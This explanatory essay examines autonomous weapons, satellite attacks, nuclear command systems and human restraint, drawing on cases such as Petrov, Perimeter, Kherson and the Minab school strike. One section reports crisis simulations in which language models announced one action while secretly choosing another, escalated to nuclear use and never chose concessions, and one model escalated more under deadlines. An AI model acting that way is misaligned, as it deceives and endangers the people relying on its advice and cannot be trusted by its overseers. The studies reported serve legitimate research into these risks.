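The United States is trying to build such interceptors as part of Golden Dome, a missile-defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Moric's *Dome of Delusion* (2025) describes a plan for interceptors and sensors on land, at sea and in space to stop ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles from any enemy. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces the space-based part to Brilliant Pebbles, an American project from the end of the Cold War in which each satellite would have carried its own sensors and interceptor. The American Institute of Physics lists earlier studies that judged such systems infeasible because of their size, cost and vulnerability to countermeasures.

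The programme's first goal is now much narrower than the order's. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, the first stage should deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike aimed at American leaders. It will rely mostly on equipment the armed forces already own. More advanced technology, such as directed-energy weapons, should follow by 2035.

The interceptors are still at the prototype stage. In April 2026 the US Space Force announced contracts worth up to $3.2 billion for 12 companies to develop them. By the end of November the Pentagon had dropped several companies after the first tests of software and propulsion, according to Bloomberg. UA.News' *SpaceX exits Golden Dome software competition in the US* says SpaceX is still competing to build the hardware, although Mint's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX out of key Golden Dome contest* gives the impression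 that it had lost its place entirely.

Cost may stop Golden Dome before engineering problems do. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the project, expects it to cost about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system that fully meets Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО* reports that the budget office estimates the interceptor network alone could cost more than $700 billion, and that Guetlein said he would abandon the network if it proved too expensive. The $185 billion plan must therefore include a much smaller network or none at all.

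An interceptor network that failed against missiles could still be dangerous to satellites. Satellites are much easier targets because they follow predictable paths and an attacker can choose when to strike. The American Physical Society assumes that each interceptor can change its velocity by 4 km/s, about enough to turn 30 degrees in low orbit. It warns that such interceptors could reach every satellite, even in geosynchronous orbit. The United States would have hundreds or thousands of anti-satellite weapons in orbit, regardless of their intended purpose.

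### Fragments from anti-satellite tests

The pieces of a destroyed satellite keep orbiting at several kilometres a second. In January 2007 China used a missile to destroy one of its own weather satellites about 860 km up, and trackers have since catalogued more than 3,000 fragments. John Crassidis, an aerospace engineer, puts the number at about 2,000 in KERA News' *What kind of problem is 34,000 pieces of space junk* (2026), but he was speaking from memory in a radio interview.

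Russia destroyed an old Soviet satellite in November 2021, at an altitude of about 480 km. The US military soon counted more than 1,500 trackable fragments. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, took shelter in the spacecraft that could carry them home, but the debris missed the station.

Altitude largely determines how long fragments last. At 480 km the thin upper atmosphere slows them, and most of those from the Russian test have already burned up. At 860 km there is much less air, so many of the Chinese fragments will stay in orbit for decades.

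All tests by the four countries have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit, according to the Secure World Foundation. Its *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2025) put these figures at 6,851 and 2,920, so about 200 pieces fell out of orbit between the two counts. The remaining pieces will probably fall more slowly because a larger share of them are in high orbits.

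Catalogues list only objects that radars and telescopes can track, generally those larger than about ten centimetres. FOD News' *New Peer-Reviewed Study Puts CRASH Clock LEO Collision Risk at 2.5 Days* cites a European Space Agency estimate of more than a million smaller pieces that could still be lethal to a satellite. In 2025 an object less than a millimetre wide hit a capsule docked at China's space station, and the crew had to delay their return to Earth.

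### How quickly would satellites collide?

In 1978 the NASA scientist Donald Kessler described how collisions in orbit could cause more collisions. Two objects collide and break into many fragments. Some of those hit other objects and create more fragments, until collisions produce debris faster than the atmosphere removes it. People often call this the Kessler syndrome.

Thiele and colleagues estimate the collision rate in a layer of space with a formula that physicists use for molecules in a gas:

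**collisions per second = ½ × n² × A × v × V**

Here n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometre, A is the area within which two satellites might hit each other, v is their typical relative speed and V is the volume of the layer. Doubling the number of satellites quadruples the collisions, because there are twice as many satellites and each has twice as many others to hit.

One estimate for the crowded layer around 550 km altitude is based on a density of one satellite per five million cubic kilometres, or about 3,600 in total. If nobody could steer them, two would pass dangerously close about every 11 days.

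The same method, applied to every tracked object in low orbit, gives the CRASH Clock, the expected time until a possible collision if all satellites stopped manoeuvring. A severe solar storm, a software failure or a successful cyberattack on the operators could stop them manoeuvring. The table uses values from the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page and, for May 2026, from FOD News. The last column applies the paper's assumption that collisions occur at random.

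| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of a possible collision within a day |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 2021 | 62 days | 1.6% |
| January 2023 | 11 days | 9% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| March 2026 | 3.0 days | 28% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

A "possible collision" includes any pass in which the centres of two satellites come within ten metres of each other, though the satellites might survive it. Thiele and colleagues also suggest a distance of 4.8 metres, based on average satellite sizes, and half that for a satellite and a piece of debris. Using those distances would lengthen the clock's time about fourfold, from 2.5 days to about 11. The clock also leaves out debris too small to track, which makes the danger look smaller than it is. Neither the choice of distance nor the omission of small debris affects the trend much.

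A first collision within days would not mean that low orbit became unusable within weeks. Lawler and Boley, in *A new CRASH Clock measures the chance of satellite collisions*, stress that the clock is not a countdown to the Kessler syndrome, though each collision makes others more likely. Thiele and colleagues say that the syndrome, a cascade of collisions, would develop over decades to centuries. Debris is therefore a slow way to destroy an enemy's satellites and a poor way to win a war. An attack on the software that controls a large constellation could work much faster, because operators would lose control of thousands of satellites at once.

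### Whom debris deters

Debris can hit anyone's satellites, so a country with many satellites has more to lose from it. RNT Foundation's *ASATs, debris, EW… Global Counter-space Report* (2026) says the United States depends on space more than any other country and owns by far the most satellites. If a debris cloud eventually destroyed 100 satellites at random, a country that owned 60% of all satellites would lose about 60. North Korea has very few satellites, so it has much less reason than the United States to avoid making debris.

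Countries without satellites still have some reason not to attack them. Their people use foreign satellites for navigation and weather forecasts, and an attacker would have to fear retaliation on the ground as well as in orbit. China is launching large satellite constellations, which should give it more reason to avoid debris than it had in 2007.

The United States, Russia, China and India all depend on satellites, yet each has created debris by destroying one in a peacetime weapons test. They may have thought a single test worth the risk, and India and the United States chose low altitudes, where most fragments soon fell out of orbit. In war, a government facing defeat might care even less about debris damaging its satellites ten years later.

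Armies may have preferred jamming so far for reasons unrelated to debris. Jamming is cheaper than launching an anti-satellite missile, its effects stop when the jammer is switched off, and it is less likely to start a wider war. Four countries have already destroyed satellites, and mainly restraint, rather than a lack of skill, now keeps them from destroying a few more in low orbit. But no country is known to have anywhere near enough missiles to destroy a constellation of 10,000 satellites one by one.

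### The test moratorium and the Outer Space Treaty

In April 2022, five months after Russia's test, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles that rise directly from Earth. More than 30 countries have made similar promises, including Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Australia and all members of the European Union. In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly voted 155 to nine to call on every state to do the same. Russia and China voted against, India abstained, and none of the three has made the promise.

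The moratorium covers only destructive tests. Countries may still own the missiles, test them against an empty point in space, or use them in a war. It also leaves out weapons based in orbit. The United States gave up little by making the promise, since it had already shown that it could hit a satellite. A later president could withdraw the promise simply by announcing it. The moratorium mainly prevents debris in peacetime, rather than reducing what anyone could destroy in a war.

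Voluntary United Nations guidelines also discourage states from deliberately creating long-lived debris, but Crassidis complains that countries do not follow them. Russia's 2021 test is a better example of this than China's 2007 test, because the General Assembly endorsed the guidelines only at the end of 2007.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is legally binding on Russia, China and the United States, and forbids them to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It does not forbid conventional weapons there, so Golden Dome's interceptors would be legal if they carried no nuclear charge. A nuclear missile that passes through space without entering orbit does not break the treaty either.

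In February 2024 American officials said Russia was developing, but had not deployed, an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the treaty. News reports said the weapon would carry a nuclear charge. President Putin denied the allegation and said Russia had always opposed nuclear weapons in space. Two months later Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the ban. Russia argued that the text was too narrow and wanted a ban on all weapons in space. The Secure World Foundation's 2025 report treats the Russian work as real, but little of the evidence behind the American claim is public.

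A nuclear weapon exploded in orbit would avoid the main technical limits on attacking satellites, because it would not need to approach each one. Radiation from the explosion would spread and stay trapped in the Earth's magnetic field. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 km above the Pacific, and over the following months the radiation disabled roughly a third of the satellites then in low orbit. A Russian weapon of this kind would also damage satellites belonging to Russia and its partners, which is one reason to doubt that Russia would use it except in desperation. Autonomy would add almost nothing, because a person could order the single explosion and software would not need to choose targets.

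### Damage on Earth

Destroying a satellite kills nobody directly unless it carries a crew. Falling debris also poses little danger. Crassidis says pieces have rarely hit people and have never killed anyone.

Dropping objects from orbit would be an inefficient way to attack a city. At 28 megajoules per kilogram, about 2,200 tonnes of orbiting material would have the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Launching it would cost about $3–6 billion at the commercial prices that the American Physical Society quotes. The objects would need engines to bring them down, and the atmosphere would burn up or slow much of what fell.

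Most of the harm on Earth would come from losing satellite services. Ships, aircraft and ambulances navigate by satellite, and some mobile-phone networks, power grids and banks use the same signals to synchronise their clocks. The number of deaths would depend on how long the services were out and how good the backups were, so it is much harder to estimate than the effect of a warhead. Some satellites also warn of nuclear attack, and a government that lost them might fear that missiles were about to follow.

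Attackers can interrupt many of these services without damaging a satellite, by jamming receivers on the ground. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) describes this jamming as "rampant". Jamming affects only the area around the jammer, while the loss of the satellites would affect much of the world. Debris in low orbit could not destroy the satellites of GPS, the American navigation system, because they orbit about 20,000 km up. Communication and imaging satellites in low orbit are more exposed to debris.

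Losing satellites would also weaken many weapons on Earth. People steer drone boats through satellite links, and many long-range drones navigate partly by satellite. An attack on satellites could therefore reduce the destruction on land and at sea, at least until militaries adapted. Drones that navigate by camera and choose their own targets would be least affected, which would give both sides a reason to build more of them.

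## What changes when the payload is nuclear?

An attacker with conventional warheads needs many weapons to do great damage, but one with nuclear warheads needs only a few. The UAE reported stopping 94% of Iran's drones. If a defence stopped the same share of 100 nuclear weapons, about six would get through, and each could wreck a city.

Nine states own roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, yet nobody has exploded one in war since 1945. Governments have held back because they feared retaliation, saw little to gain or thought using them was wrong. Countries without nuclear weapons still face technical limits, since the material for a bomb is hard to make, but the nine that have them are limited by their own restraint. Autonomy matters because it could take the decision away from the people who have held back.

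### Poseidon

Poseidon is a Russian underwater drone powered by a nuclear reactor. Russia says it can carry a nuclear warhead. *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic*, a Slovene report in Slovenske novice, traces the idea to the 1950s, when Soviet engineers gave up on a giant nuclear torpedo because they could not fit a reactor inside it. Without one, its range was only 30 km. Russia revived the idea in the early 2000s because it feared that American missile defences would stop its missiles.

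The table compares the published claims with what outsiders know. Most of the claims appear in Volny's *Nosič jaderného Armageddonu*, a Czech report. The lower speed comes from Russian experts quoted by the Chinese news site ifeng.

| Feature | Claim | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 10,000 km | Plausible with a reactor, but no public test has covered that distance |
| Top speed | 110–185 km/h | Unverified |
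| Depth | About 1,000 m | Unverified |
| Warhead | 2–100 megatons, depending on the source | Unconfirmed |
| Effect on a coast | A "radioactive tsunami" | Experts disagree about whether it is physically possible |
| Stealth | Very hard to detect | Unknown; noise at high speed might give it away |

Even two megatons is more than 130 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, but Poseidon would still have to get close to its target. If its position error were 0.5% of the distance travelled, as in the earlier example of an underwater drone, it would be 50 km off after 10,000 km. Even a very large warhead might not destroy a harbour from that distance, so the drone would need some way to correct its course near the coast.

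President Putin said that on 28 October 2025 Russia launched a Poseidon from a submarine and then started its reactor, which powered it for "some time". Dnes.bg's *Русия започна изпитанията на "Хабаровск"* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed the test. If it happened as Putin described, it showed that the reactor can start at sea. Army Recognition's *Russia claims successful launch of Poseidon nuclear submarine drone* lists capabilities that the test left unproven, including accurate guidance over long distances, quiet running, communication in the deep ocean and navigation in shallow coastal water.

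*Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that the Khabarovsk, a submarine that would carry the drone, began sea trials in the White Sea in August 2026. It probably has six launch tubes for Poseidon, and the Belgorod, which the Russian navy received in 2022, has four. The navy still has to accept the Khabarovsk, according to *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* (El Cronista, 2026). Russian experts expect the first Poseidons to go on duty before 2030.

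Poseidon is too slow to be a good weapon for starting a war from far away. At 110 km/h it would need almost four days to cover 10,000 km, while a ballistic missile takes about half an hour. William Alberque, a former arms-control official quoted by Slovenske novice, thinks Russia designed it mainly for retaliation and uses it in peacetime to frighten the West. Richard Connolly of the Royal United Services Institute sees little point in spending billions to defend against it, because Russia would use it only in a general nuclear war that had already begun. Russia can already destroy cities with missiles, so Poseidon adds little to the destruction it can cause unless missile defences improve greatly.

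Poseidon would probably count as semi-autonomous under the American definition, since people would presumably choose its target before launch. But Defence Matters, a little-known outlet, says nobody could intervene afterwards. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but a Poseidon would travel for days. Governments could agree a ceasefire in that time, and an order to stop might not reach the weapon under water.

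### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. The system went on duty in 1985, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service. Most of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers and designers, whose accounts agree on the main steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on, which gives permission in advance.
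2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, ground shocks and radiation.
3. The system checks whether its links to the military leadership still work.
4. If it detects explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If the officers act, special rockets fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining nuclear missiles.

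Accounts differ about the fourth step. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, said the officers in the bunker had to make the final decision. The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed him for *The Dead Hand* (2009), writes that the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Some other former officials have described the system as automatic once somebody switched it on.

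If Yarynich was right, Perimeter kept a human in the loop. The officers could have held back, but the system's design encouraged them to launch and gave them little basis for refusing. They would already have had permission, no contact with their superiors and no information except the sensor readings.

Yarynich also argued that Perimeter made war less likely. Leaders who expect an attack to destroy their ability to retaliate may feel they must launch as soon as they get a warning, even a doubtful one. If they trust a system to retaliate after their deaths, they can wait to see whether the warning is real. Partial automation might therefore help leaders hold back while weakening restraint further down the chain of command. That benefit depends on the leaders' trust in the system and on accurate sensors, because a false reading in a crisis could start the war that Perimeter was meant to deter.

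### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellite had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile exhaust.

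Petrov's job was to judge the warning and report it. Only the country's leaders could order an attack, and he had no launch button, though some accounts say he refused to press one. If he had reported the warning as real, his superiors might still have doubted it or waited for ground radars to confirm it. Nobody can know whether he prevented a war, but he did keep a false warning from reaching the leaders with an experienced officer backing it, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people.

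Petrov reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and he distrusted it. The computer could not take either point into account. Engineers could have programmed a rule about small attacks, but they would have had to think of it beforehand, and the same rule might have made the system ignore a real small attack.

The case also shows how unreliable a human safeguard can be. Petrov later called his decision a fifty-fifty guess. He was an engineer by training and thought colleagues with a purely military education might have passed the warning on. If a duty officer correctly rejects 95% of false alarms, the chance that at least one of 14 gets past is about 51%. A second person judging the same screen may make the same mistake.

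### Promises to keep humans in control

Since 2022, several nuclear powers have promised that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons as armed forces adopt AI, though these promises do not all cover the same thing.

| Date | Who | What people must control | Russia's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to informing leaders' decisions on nuclear use and carrying them out | None |
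| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| December 2025 | United Nations General Assembly | Command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons | Voted against |

The 2022 promise with Britain and France covers work like Petrov's because it includes the word "informing". If software judged every satellite warning and passed it straight to a president, who then ordered a launch, a human would still have made the decision. That would comply with the American statement with China but break the 2022 promise.

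None of these texts is legally binding. The 2022 promises are national policy, which a later government can change, and the November 2024 statement is not a treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" human control and urges nuclear states to publish policies to ensure it, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether a government was keeping its promises, since no state lets rivals inspect its launch software.

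The United Nations recorded 118 votes for the resolution, nine against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). These votes did not withdraw the earlier promises, but they suggest that governments willing to limit themselves do not want others to limit them. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) connects the American vote with a broader refusal to accept international control of AI. India did not vote for the resolution, yet *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026) quotes its delegate telling the United Nations in October 2026 that humans should decide on nuclear use.

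Russia's position is less clear. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts Russia among the seven of nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, that have said "in some form" that humans will remain in control. But Russia's ambassador to the United Nations has said he sees no reason for additional limits on military AI, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru. A promise that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons would not require Russia to give up Poseidon, or Perimeter as Yarynich described it, because people would still order the launch.

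### Language models in simulated crises

No government is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use. These models may still influence the decision, because armed forces are starting to use them to analyse intelligence and prepare options. Researchers have therefore tested how the models behave in fictional crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose a real one, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

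All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the games. According to Payne, Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases resulted from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had already chosen severe nuclear options in both of those games. But according to some of the paper's footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A model that seems restrained in a test may therefore behave differently when it is about to lose, which makes restraint in software hard to verify.

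There are strong reasons not to read these results as forecasts. The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Civilian deaths did not count toward winning or losing. One of the invented leaders had a high tolerance for risk, and some scenario descriptions included a warning that an opportunity might not return. No people played the same game, so nobody knows whether they would have escalated less. Payne says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that newer models may behave differently.

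Jensen and colleagues used a different method and found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 written scenarios, 76 about escalation, and asked each question five times. Depending on the model, 8–23% of the answers about escalation recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

Part of the gap between 95% and 1.9% exists because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. In Payne's study, the two sides together made an average of about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. The rest of the gap could come from the different models, the rewards for escalation or the pressure of a continuing conflict.

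The answers were also unstable, as the five runs all gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions, even though only the order of the options changed. A model whose answer may change when someone asks again is a poor basis for a nuclear decision, whether it tends to be too aggressive or too cautious. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or use most often when advising North Korea, and three recommended them more often when the text described a threat to the state's survival.

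### Chemical and biological payloads

Treaties also forbid chemical and biological weapons, whatever carries them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans their use in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban making or keeping them. An autonomous drone with such a payload would be illegal for countries that have joined these treaties, even if a person approved every attack.

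These bans depend on governments' restraint, and some governments have broken them. In December 2024 the General Assembly condemned the use of chemical weapons since 2012 in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Britain, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but inspectors concluded that it had not declared all its weapons and facilities.

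Restraint can create a technical limit if a government destroys its weapons instead of only promising not to use them. By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles under international inspection. A government that changed its mind would first have to make new weapons, which would take time and might attract attention. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable inspectors, so other countries are less likely to discover a secret programme. Nuclear-armed states have kept their warheads and could launch some of their missiles within minutes of an order.

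## Do human operators hold back?

A government that no longer restrains itself still needs people to approve targets, fly drones or fire missiles. Four things can limit the damage these people do. They can attend to only a few weapons at once, they may have time to change their minds, their conscience may stop them, and they may fear punishment.

| What limits the damage | With a human operator | With an autonomous weapon |
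|---|---|---|
| Attention | A crew flies one weapon, or a few, at a time | Mostly disappears, though people still prepare and launch the weapons |
| Time to reconsider | The operator can often break off until the last seconds | Ends at activation, unless a supervisor can stop the weapon |
| Conscience and refusal | Every operator can refuse | Moves to the few people who order, prepare and activate the weapons |
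| Fear of punishment | Operators and commanders may face trial | Moves to whoever ordered or activated the weapons |

Attention is a technical limit, because a pilot who wants to kill more people can still fly only a limited number of drones. The other three limits are forms of restraint.

The American directive keeps people responsible by requiring anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war (Mitchell Institute, 2024). Proving a crime may still become harder. A pilot who steers a drone into a farmer has seen the farmer, but a commander who activated 50 drones an hour earlier can say he expected them to find tanks.

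Making the decision earlier may improve it. Small Wars Journal (2026) imagines a commander who lets a weapon attack armoured vehicles for one hour, within fixed boundaries and under rules he has set. He may judge better than an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to click "approve". Deveraux (2026) likewise wants American policy to define human judgement across the whole engagement, instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after activation. But the commander has to predict who will enter the area during that hour, and he could not see a bus full of refugees that arrives 40 minutes after he decides.

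### Refusals and aborted strikes

A crew that guides a missile by laser can steer it into open ground if a civilian walks into view. Israel's air force has published videos of strikes that its crews broke off, but a military has little reason to publish videos of crews that saw a civilian and carried on. Leaders sometimes change their minds too. In June 2019 President Trump said he had called off strikes on Iran ten minutes beforehand because a general had told him about 150 people might die.

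Some soldiers go further and refuse. At My Lai in Vietnam in March 1968, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson saw fellow American soldiers killing villagers. He landed between them and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked the villagers. He got about a dozen people out and his report helped to end the killing, but the soldiers had already killed several hundred. Twenty-seven Israeli pilots signed a letter in 2003 refusing to bomb populated Palestinian areas. The air force grounded those still flying and continued the strikes with other pilots.

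Famous refusals cannot show how often people hold back, because a soldier who quietly aims to miss leaves no record. The American military historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed in 1947 that no more than a quarter of infantrymen in the Second World War had fired at the enemy, but later historians found no records to support his figure.

Operators who do fire may also be wrong about what they are shooting at. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a mistake he made as a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan in August 2009, when his platoon had been fighting for 20 hours. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, but it fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

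Ramos concludes that software should inform such decisions but never make them. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground, where a figure at a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. His own case only partly supports this, because an experienced human made the wrong decision, and Ramos accepts that software comparing the sensor feeds might have changed the outcome. Software given only the same reports, which all agreed, would probably have fired too. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, which is a strong argument for keeping a person accountable but a weaker one for expecting a person to prevent the error.

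### Drone pilots in Kherson

Drone pilots often see their victims more clearly than other soldiers do, because the camera shows the person until the last moment. This did not protect civilians in Kherson, a province in southern Ukraine. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian forces there had used drones to commit murder as a crime against humanity.

The Russian drone attacks began in July 2024 along more than 100 km of the Dnipro's right bank, which Ukraine controls. In a press release published in Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *UN Commission concludes that Russian armed forces' drone attacks against civilians* (2025), the UN commission calls them systematic and part of a coordinated state policy. According to the Kyiv Independent, the policy's purpose was to terrorise people and drive them out of the area, and the commission relied on more than 300 videos,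 over 600 Telegram posts and 91 interviews. RFE/RL's *Russian Drone Attacks In Ukraine's Kherson Amount To War Crimes, Says UN* reports the allegation that soldiers deliberately attacked ambulances. Russia denies that it targets civilians.

JURIST's *UN investigators* reports that roughly 150 civilians had been killed by May 2025. By October, the commission had traced similar attacks across more than 300 km in three provinces, according to UN News' *Russian army committing murder in Ukraine* (2025). Saudi Gazette (2025) reports more than 200 deaths.

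Some pilots may have refused to take part, but not enough to stop a campaign that lasted more than a year. Fear of punishment probably made pilots more likely to take part. If the attacks were state policy, a pilot had more to fear from disobeying his commander than from a foreign court.

The need for operators' attention still limited the killing. The first 150 deaths amount to about one every two days, although the Russian army launches very large numbers of small drones. Each attack occupied a crew that could have been attacking Ukrainian soldiers instead. Deaths were also lower because many residents had fled and Ukrainian forces jammed some of the drones. But with enough drones that could hunt people without pilots, Russia could attack civilians and soldiers at the same time.

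### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The attack was semi-autonomous, because people had selected the target.

The fullest account so far is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Walls separated it from the base by about 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

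The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports a New York Times finding that the planners used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, unless the planners' images were somewhat older or less detailed.

The planners also used Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data and uses AI to help choose targets. Staff had once spent hours preparing a list of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. The school was among the targets recommended for the first day. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows a fault in its software.

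It is unclear which AI models contributed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that the US military used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through Maven in the Iran war. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped select targets.

Specialists in protecting civilians might have caught the mistake, but none reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and the team at Central Command, which carried out the strike, had shrunk from ten people to one. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If each check took two hours, checking 1,000 targets would take one person about a year of full-time work, or ten people five weeks.

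Early reports blamed people instead of AI. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises one from the news site Semafor that quoted former military officials and others familiar with the operation. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* replies that human error and AI are hard to separate, because targeting software shapes how people process intelligence. Bloomberg's account supports this. People let the database go out of date, and the software then removed hours of work during which someone might have noticed the outdated information.

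United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. They concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Planners could still have aimed at the building in the mistaken belief that it was military. The investigators also found recklessness, according to Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*. The lawyer Gabor Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks they could have made a more convincing case. The US government rejects their report.

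The Pentagon has not yet given its own account. In October 2026 it still described the investigation as ongoing, although officials said the work had been almost complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers did not want to publish anything before the elections.

If the officials' account is right, the strike did not require anyone involved to be willing to bomb a school. The target list showed a Revolutionary Guard facility, so even a conscientious lawyer or launch officer would have had no reason to refuse. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to recheck the site.

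### When approval becomes a formality

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile homing on the battery's radar, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system falsely detected a missile.

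The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Petrov, by contrast, distrusted the computer that falsely reported American missiles in 1983. The Patriot deaths also weaken Ramos's suggestion that autonomous weapons may be safer in the sky. The sky contains fewer objects than a street, but crews have less time to identify an object that is moving fast.

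Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's answer over their own judgement or other evidence. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answer.

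People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among those who knew most. How hard the task was and how good the adviser was said to be also affected how often people switched.

If soldiers behave the same way, a short course on AI could make some of them trust it more than they should. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment compared people who already had different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives were at stake. Soldiers might take more care, or they might defer to the machine even more readily when tired and under fire.

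Human operators reportedly approved targets on a much larger scale in Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army knew it was wrong about 10% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

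The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their figures. Still, the two accounts are partly compatible, because a database that combines intelligence could still produce a list of suspects. The main dispute is about how carefully people checked that list.

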